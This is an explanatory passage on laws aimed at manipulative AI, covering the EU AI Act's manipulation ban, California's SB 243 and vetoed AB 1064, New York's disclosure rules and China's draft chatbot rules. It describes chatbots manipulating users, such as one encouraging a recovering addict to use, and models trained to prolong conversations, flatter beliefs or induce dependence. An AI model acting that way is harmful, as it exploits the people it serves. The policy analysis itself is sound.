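The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if a person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

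The Act refers to a technique's effect as well as its objective, and its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, state that the provider need not have intended the harm. The ban could therefore cover manipulation that feedback training produces without anyone planning it. But the threshold is high. A chatbot that encourages a recovering addict to take a small dose could well meet it, while one that leaves thousands of people slightly less willing to apologise probably would not. The Act bans an outcome and doesn't specify which rewards companies may train on.

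California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators who know a user is a minor must also remind that user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required similar disclosures and crisis procedures since November 2025. A company can meet all these requirements by adding notices and filters to a model it trained to prolong conversations.

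Lawmakers have also considered rules about the objective itself. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but the legislature removed that requirement. A second California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or engagement over safety guardrails, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Two months later, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers of humanlike chatbots from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence.

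Rules against rewarding a model for keeping people talking address the training signal more directly than rules requiring reminders, but they are harder to enforce. A regulator can see whether an app displays a reminder every three hours. To check what a company rewarded, the regulator would need its training records, including the measures it used to choose between versions of the model.
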